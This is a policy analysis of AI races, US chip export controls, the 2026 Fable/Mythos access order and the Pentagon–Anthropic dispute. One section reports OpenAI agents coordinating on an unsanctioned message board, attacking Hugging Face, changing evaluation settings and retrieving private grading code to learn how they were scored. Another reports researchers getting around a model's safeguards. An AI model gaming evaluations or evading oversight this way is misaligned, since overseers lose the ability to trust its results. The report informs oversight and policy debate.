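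If methods keep spreading this fast, an American lead will be too short to allow much safety work, but a Chinese lead would also be less frightening. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could pull decisively ahead, partly because the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could quickly change that. A developer that kept its best models for internal use would also give rivals less to distil.

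Past behavior gives little reason to expect a leader to use its lead to improve safety. In 2023, when OpenAI seemed far ahead of its competitors, it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, never kept the promise. Trump has treated reviews of new models as a possible threat to the American lead, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the government to use the lead to take such precautions. However, OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra with rivals close behind, and a different president might make different choices. The formal models also give different results on whether a longer lead makes a competitor more careful.

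The likelihood of losing control can support either building superintelligence or holding back, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. But it should hold back if its project adds more than 10 percentage points of risk from war or a domestic coup, or if an agreement would cut the chance of China building one below 10%.

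Experts can't supply reliable numbers for this calculation. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043, but such a system might not escape control.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the chance of losing control of AI also depends on how decisive the leader's advantage is. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to copy the leader or interfere, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the AI. This makes it hard to believe both that the winner would become dominant and that its AI would probably be safe. Someone who expects gradual progress can worry less about losing control, but has much less reason to race.

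## What do restrictions on chips and models achieve, and at what cost?

The length of the American lead depends partly on what China can buy. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese companies. In June 2026 it also used export controls to block foreigners' access to two AI models for 18 days.

### How chip controls work

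Making an AI chip takes several companies. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and a foundry (a contract manufacturer such as TSMC) prints them on silicon. Packaging firms then join the silicon to high-bandwidth memory. Foundries depend on toolmakers, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns.

The United States can restrict several of these steps at once, even abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or software.

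Whether the controls cover a chip depends mainly on its total processing performance. Regulators calculate this by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores nearly 16,000, well above the main limit of 4,800.

Companies design chips to fit the limits. The first US rule, from October 2022, covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the US government replaced the data-exchange limit with one on performance density, a chip's performance divided by its area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the same revision extended licensing requirements to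 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

Anyone who wants to export a controlled chip must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If a chip falls under a "presumption of denial", BIS will normally refuse the licence. Enforcement relies heavily on sellers, who have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, so that others need a licence to supply it.

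According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, and added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled goods. They also broadened restrictions on supplying advanced factories. Holland & Knight (2024) explains that the restrictions now cover factories that make processors with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

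### The worldwide rule and the H200

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with conditions that depended on the destination, the amount of compute and the buyer's security (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). The Trump administration announced that spring that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how well worldwide licensing would have worked.

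President Trump then began to allow some sales to China. In December 2025 he announced an agreement with President Xi Jinping to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. The chips bound for China had to pass through the United States, where a third party had to test them and the government collected a 25% tariff.

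By May the Commerce Department had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that the companies held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government. Officials wanted them to use domestic chips, and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

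Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could still rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, largely because data centres there could sell computing time to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology.

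A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended that policy. A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), this is the capacity of about 750 H100s, which is too little to train a frontier model.

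Under the rule, a foreign data centre also needs permission to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a foreign company can't get around the limit by training a model itself and then supplying it to a Chinese firm. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence as well, unless they are for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

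Chinese companies are still allowed to rent chips in data centres in the United States, and to use chips abroad to recommend products or videos. The first exception makes some sense if the American government mainly wants to be able to monitor the compute and cut off access to it.

The rule on remote access to advanced AI chips has a legal weakness. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously asked Congress for a law covering such access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that request. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect.

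### How much have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers have less compute than they want. Smugglers had brought several hundred thousand chips into China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies have rented many in Malaysia. Smugglers would have had little reason to do this, and companies would probably have rented fewer chips in Malaysia, if the same chips had been freely available in China. It is much harder to work out how much of the shortage the controls have caused.

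The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and the capital spending of its largest technology companies is about 7.5 times that of their Chinese counterparts. The difference in spending could explain the whole gap in compute, but it may partly be a result of restrictions on chips, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better ones. Epoch AI's figures on compute by country can't show how much of the gap is due to the restrictions.

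The H200 sales are more informative, because the American government relaxed a control and China turned most of the chips down. An H200 has the same peak computing performance as an H100, so the chips held in Hong Kong equalled about 600,000 H100s, or nearly a third of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. At least some of the shortage in 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also says that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Beijing might have accepted the chips if it had not learned from earlier controls that depending on American suppliers was dangerous.

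The controls on tools and memory have a clearer effect. Huawei produces only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia, even though it has buyers for all the chips it can make and Chinese electricity is plentiful. Epoch AI forecasts that this fraction will shrink further by 2028, assuming Huawei can't get foreign memory, which the December 2024 rules restrict. The forecast would be wrong if Chinese memory makers improved faster than Epoch AI assumes or if Huawei found a way to buy memory abroad.

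Critics reply that the controls give Huawei and its suppliers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Investors seem to agree. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reported that after BIS released the remote-access rule, shares in SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, rose by as much as 9% in a day, while those of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%. The controls can hurt Chinese AI developers and also help Chinese chipmakers, though the extra demand helps chipmakers most once they have enough tools and memory to meet it.

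DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised American officials in January 2025, is mostly evidence that the first threshold for chip controls was badly set. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed and the 2023 rule banned. R1 is weaker evidence for the common claim that the controls fail because engineers find ways to use less compute. Efficient methods also help American developers as soon as they become public, and if both countries get twice as much out of each chip, the American advantage in compute stays the same.

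Chip controls don't stop distillation, because a developer needs only an account with an American company to collect its models' answers. How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed, and outsiders can't easily check because even open-weight developers rarely publish their training data.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 13-month lead over China in AI capability, which distillation halves to 6.5 months. As a rough calculation, if the American advantage in training compute would have been only 4 to 1 without controls, instead of 16 to 1, the same conversion from compute to time would give a lead of 6.5 months before distillation and just over three months after it. The controls would then account for about half of the present lead. The 4 to 1 ratio is invented, but the controls can't have added more than the present 6.5 months unless China would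 have been ahead without them.

The remote-access rule could add to that if BIS enforces it well. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. Smuggling might grow under the rule, because companies that lose access to rented chips may turn to smuggled ones.

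The cost to American chipmakers is probably small while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia replied that sales to other customers waiting for its newest chips could make up the difference.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

Until June 2026, American export controls restricted the chips and tools behind AI but not the use of finished models. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend important software.

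On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control to target specific AI models. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

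The letter cited national security without giving details. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had responded recklessly and had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously. According to the same report, the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Another outlet, relying on anonymous sources, linked the order to fears that a group with ties to China might exploit the workaround.

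Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had at first given no details and had asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

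Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported, after two weeks of tests, that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the order did very little to keep this capability from China, which already had it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the flaws and the models could check it. The government has not published evidence for its more alarming account.

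Allies got no special treatment. Britain's government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost its access, and the order interrupted talks about giving Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which wanted it for defence. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the European Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission then had to negotiate with the White House to get its access back.

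The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, wrote that the threat of an American "kill switch" had become real. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right called for European independence in AI (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99%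 of the time, but it rejects harmless programming requests more often too.

The order therefore produced a small improvement in safety and a closer relationship between Anthropic and government testers. The government might have achieved both by ordering a fix to the safeguards without mentioning nationality. Instead, it showed its allies that they could lose the best American models overnight without being told why. The order was not quite a one-off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

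### China's countermeasures

China can also restrict supplies that other countries need, mostly minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, and about 80% of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, just after the new American rules on memory chips and chip factories, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many weapons, and in October it widened those controls.

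China used its mineral controls to get an American technology control suspended. In late October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the ban and the October controls. In the same negotiations, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that this rule extends licence requirements to any company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List or certain other lists, so a listed firm can't simply buy through a subsidiary.

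China's suspension of its minerals ban is short and easy to reverse. In November 2026 the government extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027. The ban on supplying American military users stayed in force throughout, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on AI itself, in a draft list of 23 technologies that includes some large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that China would forbid some exports, such as online services built on models trained with the state's most sensitive data. Others, including some tools that find software flaws, would need a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register any export of these technologies in advance.

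ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that in recent years China has used this list for technologies in which it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. It doesn't dominate AI, so the draft gives it little leverage over the United States for now. The draft may be more useful for keeping Chinese technology and companies from coming under foreign control, because a sale that gives a foreigner control of a listed technology would also have to be registered. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

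That exemption protects one of China's main sources of influence. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers, trailing the leaders, gave up revenue by publishing their models' parameters but gained trust and users worldwide. Many of those users are American. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk, recommended keeping the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

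Open-weight models give China a different kind of power from the minerals ban, and they aren't a response to chip controls in the way the ban was. China could stop publishing new models, but it can't switch off one that an American company has already downloaded, the way Washington switched off Fable. That may be a reason for a foreign business that remembers June 2026 to choose the Chinese model. The business would instead take on the risk that the model contains hidden flaws or biases, which are hard to find even with access to the parameters.

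### Bargaining power or lost trust?

If China wants chips badly enough, the United States might offer them in exchange for restraint. Chips could then serve as the payment that made mutual restraint an equilibrium in the invented game between a leader and a follower. The opposing argument is that each new control convinces China that the United States wants to hold it back, so China has no reason to believe any American promise about AI.

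Controls have had bargaining value in trade. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the Busan truce, in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting its minerals. The two governments have so far traded concessions on controls for concessions on tariffs and minerals, but there is no public sign that China has accepted a limit on AI in return for chips.

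The controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety, either. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). BIS then released the remote-access rule three days before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against their understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet both sides promised more cooperation on AI at the summit, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Five days later, China extended its pause on the minerals ban. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA reports that no written statement mentions this.

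These promises require little of either side. A limit on training frontier models would require far more trust, and the controls are a bigger obstacle to such a limit. To give up some of its AI development in exchange for chips, China would have to believe that the chips would keep coming. The Commerce Department is responsible for export controls and had been approving H200 sales that year, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the remote-access rule. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt whether any one American official can make a promise that the others will keep. This commitment problem would exist even if both leaders were sincere.

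The purpose of the controls also matters, because a government can more easily trade away a restriction it imposed to gain leverage than one it imposed to keep its rival permanently behind. The rules of December 2024 had the second purpose. American officials would have to decide whether they want a longer lead more than an agreement, and so far they have not had to make that choice in public.

The longer the United States waits to offer China advanced chips, the less valuable the offer becomes. China turned down most of the H200s it could have had, and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority is to wean itself off American technology within two to three years. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If both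 timetables hold, the United States will offer Blackwell chips at about the time China stops needing them.

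## Who has the upper hand, governments or AI companies?

Governments can give orders that AI companies have to obey, but they often depend on the same companies to find out which orders make sense. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's best AI models offline with a single letter. But it had learned of the weakness that concerned it from Amazon researchers, and it relied on Anthropic to build the fix.

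### Do AI companies rival states?

Some writers rank the largest technology companies alongside countries. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who writes that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) think accounts of a simple struggle between companies and states leave out half of what happens. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. Each can weaken or strengthen the other, and the paper gives one case for each direction.

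| | Weakens the other side | Strengthens the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company acts on state** | Meta, whose platforms Russia used to interfere in American elections | DeepSeek, whose models serve the Chinese government |
| **State acts on company** | The EU's laws on digital platforms and AI | Deregulation and support for data centres under Trump |

The Meta case is weak evidence that a company can overpower a state. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election, and critics say Meta's recommendation algorithms helped spread their material. But this was one state acting against another through a company's product, and Singh and Reuel concede that it is hard to tell whether companies like Meta mean to undermine states. Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, when the platforms were helping Russians get around their government's account of the war in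 Ukraine.

The EU can fine a large platform up to 6% of its yearly turnover under the Digital Services Act. DeepSeek, by contrast, strengthens the Chinese government. Hundreds of products and public services in China use its models, which comply with Chinese law by avoiding subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

In the United States, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres by 2029 through a project called Stargate. Most of that money is private, so the government mainly contributes political backing and fewer rules.

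Singh and Reuel don't measure how much power either side gains or loses, so their four cases can't show who has more. They mention that Google, Amazon and OpenAI are valued above the GDP of many small countries, but that comparison overstates the companies' size. A valuation is what investors think all of a company's future profits are worth, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Unlike any AI company, the British East India Company, another of their examples, had a private army and collected taxes.

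The claim that companies rival states is more convincing for small countries. Segal warns that a company could cut a weaker state off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or regulation. The company couldn't easily do this to the United States, which has authority over its managers and data centres. Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, even though its interests sometimes differ from those of technology companies.

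### What only the company knows

Developers' biggest advantage over governments is knowledge, and they can withhold much of it even after they release a model. When OpenAI released GPT-4, for instance, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. Regulators have small budgets and few specialists, so they may have to ask the companies they regulate to explain the technology.

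Outside evaluators have the expertise to investigate AI incidents, but they need access to companies' records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could examine what the agents had done to its systems but not what they were trying to achieve. The independent evaluator METR investigated their aims and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. METR could hardly have worked this out without OpenAI's records.

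OpenAI has also disclosed that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in thezvi's *AI #195*). There was no outside victim to report this, so probably nobody else would have known if OpenAI had kept quiet.

A company also has some control over what its staff tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said its investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.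 Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise a real safety concern and break a confidentiality rule while doing it. Outsiders can't tell how much each explains the dismissals, because OpenAI has the findings of its investigation and most of the evidence. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff in future, even if the company had good reason to fire them.

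### Does lobbying change the rules?

The number of firms lobbying the US government on AI nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while lobbying on subjects such as immigration stayed fairly level. In Latin America and elsewhere, journalists documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions by technology companies between 2012 and 2025.

These figures count attempts at influence. Regulatory capture is a stronger charge. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2014 book by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines it as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, a researcher has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry was responsible.

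Most of the evidence about AI shows only that companies have access to government. For example, industry makes up a growing share of the witnesses at congressional hearings. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend future military technologies. Its three co-leaders include Elon Musk, whose companies develop frontier AI, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued over its secrecy and membership, and a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). But the project's final recommendations were still to come in late November, so nobody could yet show that it had changed what the military buys.

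In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. That influence would be hard to see in a vote. But the interviews only record what experts believe, and can't show how different the rules would have been without it.

AI companies' lobbying has had mixed results. Companies objected to Colorado's AI law before the state weakened it, but so did the federal government. Companies lobbied heavily in the EU before it shifted its focus to competitiveness, but Europe's weak economy was also pushing it that way. The industry lost the fights over Connecticut's law and the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Lobbying seems to work best when politicians already have another reason to agree.

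Lobbying totals also combine efforts to weaken rules with efforts to strengthen them. Two days before the June order, Anthropic had called for the US government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. A company can ask for strict rules because it fears an accident, because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more, or both.

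### What governments can do to a company

Governments don't need to understand a model to put pressure on its developer. They can fine the company, shut it out of a market or refuse it an export licence. As large customers, they can also set conditions in their contracts. Singh and Reuel add that governments can restrict a company's access to electricity, which matters more as data centres grow. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than double what they used when it made the forecast.

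A government can use these powers for safety, but it can also use them against a company that is being careful. The US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case so far.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not at first see these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance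 after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department replied that it should decide how to use its tools. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

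On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated the company as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger.

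After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

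Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The department's whole case rested on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But nobody disputed in court that once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what the department asks it.

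The government's conduct also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic.

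The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, so it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design it to refuse authorised military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the ruling in California.

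Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

### Who was right, and who won?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Declining to buy Claude might not have solved the problem, because contractors build it into products they sell to the department.

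The reply is that the department could have dealt with both problems in its contracts. It tests each new version of Claude before use, which should reveal many unwanted refusals, and it could have told contractors to leave Claude out of particular systems. Lin found nothing in the record showing which milder measures the department had considered. Katsas's argument is stronger for future versions of Claude, which Anthropic does control, than for those already in use. Testing also can't reveal everything. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

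For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling still blocks the ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

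Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But its valuation rose during the dispute, and it still refuses to allow the two uses. The government also found Anthropic hard to do without. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk.

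Competition between developers helped the Pentagon a great deal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal made the department's threat to leave Anthropic more credible. Like a company that slows down alone in Gan's model, the only developer to keep a restriction may do little more than lose business to its rivals. A law against both uses would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

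A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did so even though the dispute could have helped their own companies win business. AI developers need such employees, who may therefore modestly limit how far companies go to please the government.

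The US government has the upper hand over any one AI developer when it is willing to use its powers and can buy from another. But when the Pentagon coerced Anthropic, it got another supplier without changing Anthropic's policy or establishing whether Claude was safe for the disputed uses.

### How could governments learn more?

Government testing institutes can evaluate a model without relying on the developer's claims, as American and British testers did with the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download. To test a closed model before its release, however, American officials generally need the developer to volunteer. The institutes are also vulnerable to political shifts. Chesterman points out that Britain and the United States had both renamed theirs within two years of the 2023 safety summit, as attention moved away from safety.

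A government can also demand tests as a customer. The Defense Department and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision. This works for products the government buys, but not for models a developer keeps for internal use.

Mandatory disclosure, such as California's and the EU's requirements to report serious incidents, can cover those too. But if no report arrives, the regulator can't tell whether there was no incident or the company missed or hid one. These requirements are also too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

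Outside auditors can check what a company reports, and there is good evidence from pollution audits about how to employ them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Under the White House Accord, AI companies choose their own auditors. Auditing a model is harder than measuring smoke, but auditors have the same incentive to please whoever pays them.

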